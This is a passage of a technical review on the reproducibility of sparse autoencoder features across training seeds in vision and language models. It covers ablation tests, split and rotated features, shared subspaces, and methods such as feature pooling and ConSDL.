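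Removing the image with the largest difference still left an output error of 0.446, and the difference was spread across many parts of the images, so one odd photograph does not explain the failure either. Comparing the weights or codes more carefully would not have revealed the failure, because it comes from how the rest of the encoder uses the contributions.

Later layers can also make two features more alike. Six of the eight pairs failed at the layer but passed at the output on the original scoring images. This could be much more common for end-to-end SAEs, because their training lets feature directions vary in ways that don't affect the later layers. The layer rule might reject many good pairs from such SAEs.

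### Which pairs to send to the full test

The layer rule saves the most time when many layers follow the edit. Li timed both procedures on 500 photographs using the same type of accelerator:

| Added time per pair | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer rule | 0.010 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Ablation comparison | 1.081 seconds | 0.136 seconds |

At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule is about 100 times faster than the ablation comparison. Li's figure for the ablation comparison divides the time for each ablation of a first feature among four matches, but comparing two complete SAEs of 6,144 features would need two ablations per pair. That would take about three hours, while the layer rule would take about a minute. Both methods also need one ordinary pass over the images, which took a few seconds. For a large language model and a long text, the difference in speed could determine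 whether a full comparison is practical.

How much screening to do depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting a good pair usually just leaves a usable match unused. Accepting a bad pair is worse, because someone may then edit the retrained SAE's feature and get a result they didn't expect. Li makes this distinction, and the pair with the persistent disagreement is an example of the more harmful error.

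By this standard, the layer rule's lower error count is somewhat misleading. It rejects far fewer good pairs than the cosine rule, but it accepts more bad ones at DINOv2 layer 6 (10 against 4) and SigLIP layer 11 (10 against 1). If accepting a bad pair is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the cosine rule is better in both settings. In the half-width setting, the layer rule makes fewer errors of both kinds. These counts are small, and the comparison could come out differently in another model.

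Li also proposes combining the rules. The researcher accepts their prediction where they agree and runs the ablation comparison where they disagree. This means running the comparison on 37, 63 and 68 of the 2,560 pairs, and it leaves 27, 13 and 26 errors among the rest. Most of these errors are good pairs that both rules rejected. The scheme can accept a bad pair only if both rules do, so it accepts at most 4, 1 and 11 bad pairs.

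The combined scheme is a sensible way to estimate how many features recur across seeds. It is less suitable for choosing features to edit, because it still accepts a few bad pairs. For editing, researchers can use the layer rule to discard poor candidates and then run the ablation comparison on every pair they plan to use. At DINOv2 layer 6, testing all 290 pairs that the layer rule accepts would take less than ten minutes.

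### What a passing pair does not show

The two features in a pair that passes the ablation comparison may not have the same human-readable meaning. Li planned to test whether passing features keep their names across seeds, using the object outlines in the COCO photographs. This test required at least a tenth of the sampled features to have names and at least 50 named pairs in each group, and no setting met both requirements. A feature got a name only if one object category covered at least half of its activity, but for the median feature the best category covered only 8% to 10%.

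When both features in a passing pair had names, the names always agreed (12, 24 and 165 pairs). But the names also agreed in nearly all of the few failing pairs that had them, so we can't tell from these data whether passing pairs are more likely to share a name. Many features may respond to textures or parts of objects, which COCO doesn't label. Li suggests repeating the comparison with more detailed annotations.

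Passing also doesn't show that a feature matters much to the model. Li took the features in each SAE that passed with all four other SAEs and compared them with random sets of the same size from the same SAE. At DINOv2 layer 6, the passing features always explained more of the layer's variance. In the half-width setting, they explained more than all 200 random sets in only one of the five SAEs, and less than most random sets in two others.

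A feature can also recur across seeds without causing the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. For example, the crosscoder features in Fujisawa and Kondo's ICML 2026 study of a fine-tuned model were stable but not detectably causal for the task. They may still have had a small effect. With 100 paired comparisons, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

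As a control, they trained crosscoders with the original model on both sides, so no difference between models could exist. When both sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders produced features specific to one side. When the sides received separate halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as the real comparison did, and these were about as stable across seeds. Stable features can therefore reflect a systematic difference in the data unrelated to fine-tuning.

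Fujisawa and Kondo did not use Li's ablation comparison to establish stability, and passing it would still leave open whether a change in the output affects a task. Answering that requires a separate experiment with its own control.

Other crosscoder features do appear to affect behaviour. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, report a small set of features that mediate tool calling in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning. The two studies differ in model, task and type of crosscoder, so they don't contradict each other.

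Stable features may also be ones that researchers could have found without an SAE. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In most training configurations for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, over half of the features that recurred across seeds corresponded to the model's neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activity separately).

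### What a study should report

Li recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass the ablation comparison and how many have a high decoder cosine. Benchmark scores for whole SAEs can't replace either number. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored nearly as well as those trained on 500 million on a benchmark of how selectively ablation affects one class of text. Automatic descriptions sometimes scored better with less data, even though few features matched strictly.

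A study that matches features across seeds should report:

- **Training:** the model and layer, the SAE design, the number of features, the average number active per token and the number of training tokens. It should also state what the seed changed and whether the initial weights were independent.
- **Matching:** the procedure, whether cosines were signed, and how the study treated features that rarely or never fire. Jedryszek and Crook, for example, exclude features whose own encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine of 0.1 or less.
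- **Decoder cosines:** the whole distribution or several summaries of it, next to the chance level. *PhysSAE* gives the mean, the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A mean alone can hide the two clusters of close and poor matches that Paulo and Belrose found.
- **Layer error:** the share of pairs that pass, with the decoder cosine, code cosine and size ratio given separately.
- **Output tests:** the inputs, the output compared, the minimum effect, the bound, and the pass rates for both real and control pairs. If the study screened pairs first, it should count bad pairs accepted and good pairs rejected separately.
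- **Uncertainty:** the number of SAEs, whether the intervals cover new features or new seeds, and which analyses the researchers planned before seeing the results.

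## Features without a single counterpart

Many features have no good match in the other run, so a study that tests only its matches omits them. In Paulo and Belrose's nine-seed comparison, they made up about 35% of features. An unmatched feature may be absent from the other SAE, or it may be split there into several narrower features. The two SAEs may also cover the same set of directions but divide it into features differently. All three cases produce low decoder cosines, but a combination of the other SAE's features might replace a split or rearranged feature, whereas none can replace an absent one.

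### Interpretable features that another run lacks

Some unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose scored an automatically generated description of each feature by how well it predicted which of 200 passages activated that feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also had high scores.

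One such feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. The partner's description, about characters embedded in longer words, was vague and scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples for a large contrast in scores, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are.

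Their conclusion that one run misses interpretable features is fair for individual features, but several features of the second SAE could still each respond to some of those citations. One could check this by measuring how well the second SAE reconstructs the activation along the unmatched feature's direction, on the tokens where that feature fires. A poor reconstruction would suggest that the feature is really absent.

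Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2, which recur in at most 5% of other runs, tend to respond to spelling. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

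### How much unstable features matter

Unstable features also contribute less to the model's predictions. In the comparison described earlier, Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed the codes of four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Zeroing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the next-token loss much more.

They drew each random set of features ten times. They also repeated the test after rescaling each masked reconstruction to its original length, so that a shorter vector alone could not cause the damage.

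The unstable group fired more often in total, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result. But an average over many features can hide a few important ones, so anyone relying on a particular unstable feature should still measure that feature's own effect.

### One feature split over several

Suppose a feature in one SAE fires with code 1 on two tokens, one showing a dog facing left and the other a dog facing right. A second SAE has a separate feature for each token, both with the same decoder direction as the original. Matching can pair the original with only one of these features. That match has a decoder cosine of 1 but misses half of the original's activity, so its layer error is 0.5. Adding the other feature's contribution brings the error to zero.

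Such splits are easiest to find between dictionaries of different sizes or designs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found them by stitching SAEs of different sizes together. On CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* describes a ReLU SAE feature for beer-related objects that had five counterparts in a dictionary trained by another method, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The counterparts responded to narrower things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

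In feature absorption, a related problem, a general feature stops firing on some inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. A feature for words starting with L might not fire on "lion" if another feature responds to that word. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, partly because longer training increases absorption but makes SAEs from different seeds more alike. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they caution that the usual measure was not designed for SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

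Li tested directly whether several features could do the work of one, using two ways of building a replacement from the second SAE:

- **Greedy selection** adds up to eight features, one at a time. At each step it picks the feature whose contribution brings the sum closest to the original's contribution.
- **Ridge regression** uses all the second SAE's features and gives each a fixed weight, which can be negative. It chooses the weights that best reproduce the original's contribution, with a small penalty on large weights.

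Li fitted both replacements on one set of 500 images, ablated them on another and applied the usual bound of 0.25 to the output error.

| Passing, of 2,560 | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy selection | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

The greedy totals hardly differ from those for single matches. If clean splits like the one in the dog example were common, greedy selection should have found many of them, because the narrower features would add up to the original. Ridge regression gained 41, 47 and 62 pairs. In each setting, at most 11 of the passing pairs were weak matches, meaning that their decoder or encoder cosine was 0.7 or less. None of the weak matches had passed as single features, so at least 30, 36 and 51 of the gains came from strong matches. Combining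 features therefore mostly improved pairs that were already close.

The SAEs within each setting had the same width, so splits were probably less common than they would be between a small dictionary and a large one. The search could also have missed combinations that agree only at the output.

### The same plane with different axes

Two runs can also span the same space without sharing a feature. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every cosine between the two pairs is 0.71 in size, yet both pairs span the same plane. The best pairing just passes the usual threshold of 0.7, although its layer error can't be below 0.5. In four dimensions, a suitable rotation makes every cosine 0.5 in size. No feature then has a match at 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

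Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features in GPT-2 arise this way. Their first evidence is that unstable features fill fewer of the layer's dimensions than stable ones (59% to 65%, against about 80%, as mentioned earlier). These figures are effective ranks. To compute one, they put a group's decoder directions into a matrix and found its singular values σₖ, which measure how strongly the directions extend along a set of perpendicular axes. With pₖ as each singular value's share of their sum,

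effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

If the directions extend equally along r axes and not at all along the rest, this equals r. The range for unstable features comes from a stricter and a looser definition of instability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared groups of equal size because a larger group could have a higher rank by containing more directions.

They then tested whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same subspace. They took the r main axes of one run's unstable features and computed the share of the squared length of another run's unstable features that lay along them. This share was close to the share captured by the second run's own main axes.

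This test alone is weaker than it sounds because the subspace is large. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would, on average, capture 59% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction. The comparison needs that baseline, and preferably also one that uses the main axes of the whole dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide more specific evidence. They trained a logistic regression to recognize one run's unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to other runs. It did almost as well on those runs as on the original, with F1 scores of about 0.67 to 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features that are flagged.) About a tenth of features are unstable, so flagging every feature would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognizable region that is similar across runs, although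 the classifier can't show that they are rotations of one another.

### A synthetic dictionary with a shared plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace alone could make features unstable. They built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in one plane (a rank-2 subspace). Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds.

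The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly in every run. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions less well. Yet the subspaces these features spanned in different runs were clearly more alike than random subspaces. The same pattern appeared with other ranks and other numbers of active features.

The experiment shows that data with a crowded subspace can produce both stable and unstable features. But rotation within the plane can't fully explain a rate of one quarter. Two directions in a plane match at 0.7 if they are within about 46 degrees of each other. If another run had 20 directions spread at random around the plane, at least one would be that close to a given feature in the plane more than 99% of the time. The learned features must therefore lie partly outside the plane, or some runs must have only a few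 features in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that some information about the 20 true directions remains in what the SAE fails to reconstruct. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable feature fired and subtracted the contributions of all the other features. If the SAE has learned the generic directions correctly, what remains is close to one of the true directions in the plane. Clustering these remainders and using the cluster centres as decoder directions brought the dictionary closer to the true directions. This is a diagnostic, not a practical fix, because it requires knowing how many true directions there are. Retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve the reconstruction.

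### Concepts that form curves

A language model might have crowded subspaces because some concepts vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie along smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds). Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly.

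An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. Suppose the hours of the day form a circle in a plane. One run might learn features centred on 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00, and another might learn features centred on 03:00, 09:00, 15:00 and 21:00. Each feature's nearest counterpart would then be 45 degrees away, and neither set would be more correct than the other.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes for how SAE features cover the curve. In capture, one small group of features spans the whole curve and is active at every point on it. In shattering, different features cover separate stretches. In dilution, many overlapping features fire at each point. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. When the curve represented calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

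They suggest that features are unstable across seeds because many bases or tilings can represent the same curve. The explanation is plausible, but their main experiments vary the SAE's design and sparsity instead of its seed. It also doesn't obviously fit the GPT-2 results, where unstable features mostly respond to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar possibility, that different runs find different ways of turning a nonlinear feature into linear ones.

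### Why sharing a subspace may not be enough

Li's ridge regression almost never found a weighted sum of one run's features that could replace a weakly matched feature from the other run. This is compatible with the finding that unstable features share a subspace, because a replacement has to fit the codes as well as the directions.

In the rotated-axes example, suppose each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction and the biases are zero. On the activation (1, 1), both features of the first SAE have code 1. In the second SAE, the feature along (0.71, 0.71) has code 1.41 and the other has code 0. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, the first with two features and the second with one.

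Ablating the first SAE's first feature subtracts (1, 0). The only active feature in the second SAE contributes (1, 1), so a weighted replacement can only subtract a multiple of (1, 1). The best choice is (0.5, 0.5), which has a layer error of 0.5, twice the usual bound. The second SAE's directions span the plane, but on this token its codes don't separate the two parts that the first SAE separates.

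Some of this mismatch may come from the encoder rather than the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* reports that, on artificial data generated from 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions with a mean cosine of 0.98, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the dictionary fixed and optimizing the codes separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.98. This optimization didn't help when the dictionary was wrong. For a TopK SAE that had failed to learn 12,288 directions, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

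The two studies also differ too much to compare directly. Gerasimov and colleagues used TopK SAEs on a language model, while Li used ReLU SAEs on vision encoders. About 10% of the GPT-2 features were unstable across 95 comparisons, whereas 80% of Li's pairs at DINOv2 layer 6 were weak matches. Many of Li's weak matches may therefore involve features that Gerasimov and colleagues would not call unstable.

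Ablating whole groups would better test for a shared subspace. In the example, removing both features subtracts (1, 1) in either SAE, so the groups have identical effects even though no single feature in one SAE has the same effect as a single feature in the other. A study could remove all the features that cover a subspace in each run and compare the ablation fingerprints, with random groups of similar frequency and size as a control. Passing this test would justify transferring an edit of the whole group from one SAE to the other, but not an edit of one feature within it.

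### Finding groups to compare

Such a test first needs a way to find the groups, and decoder cosine may be a poor one. Features that span a subspace can be perpendicular, and features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they fire, using an Ising model from statistical physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

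p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other features. Strong couplings of either sign can indicate a group, because features for different stretches of the same curve may rarely fire together.

In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the three groups. The probability that one feature fires when another does also separated them, but decoder cosine and the correlation of the codes did not. The test used only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of recovery unreliable because features with mixed roles blur the groups.

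*Beyond SAEs* grouped CLIP features with similar decoder directions into clusters and compared the clusters across seeds. For Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, it reports a rank correlation of only 0.22 between runs in cluster size. If instability only rearranged features within these clusters, their sizes should have agreed better. But this result doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because a subspace can contain directions from several clusters.

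### Pooling features from several runs

Another option is to build one dictionary from the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this on GPT-2:

1. They pooled the features of several independently trained SAEs, keeping a feature only if its cosine with every feature already in the pool was below 0.7.
2. They estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared among the source SAEs.
3. They used the 16,384 features that reappeared most often to start a new SAE and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

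The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. It scored slightly better on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and on automatic descriptions (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090 against 0.107). An SAE built from the least reproducible features reconstructed the activations worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same length of time.

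Some unstable features seem to help reconstruction. The brief training rewarded only better reconstruction, and it changed some of the selected features into ones that recur less often. Leaving rarely recurring features out of the pool could therefore discard useful directions.

Pooling requires several training runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues tested it in one setting. Two dictionaries built from the same pool would agree partly because they started from the same features, so building each from a separate set of seeds would give a fairer measure of how reproducible the method is.

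### Training more consistent dictionaries

Researchers can also change training so that individual runs agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

*Beyond SAEs* proposes replacing the encoder. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds each input's codes by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It then refits the active codes without the penalty, which would otherwise keep them too small, and updates the dictionary. Another penalty discourages features that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

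ConSDL had a mean decoder cosine of 0.84 and a mean code correlation of 0.78 between seeds, across two vision and two language models, three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs. Against the best competing design on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%, so the main improvement is in the codes. That could make single features easier to carry across seeds, since differences in the codes made the replacement fail in the rotated example. An ablation comparison would test this directly.

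Without the penalty on similar directions, a version for CLIP had a higher decoder cosine between seeds (0.85 against 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates of others. Near-duplicate features can therefore make a dictionary look more reproducible. ConSDL also takes more computation than an ordinary SAE. It has been tested only on small models, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for models with billions of parameters.
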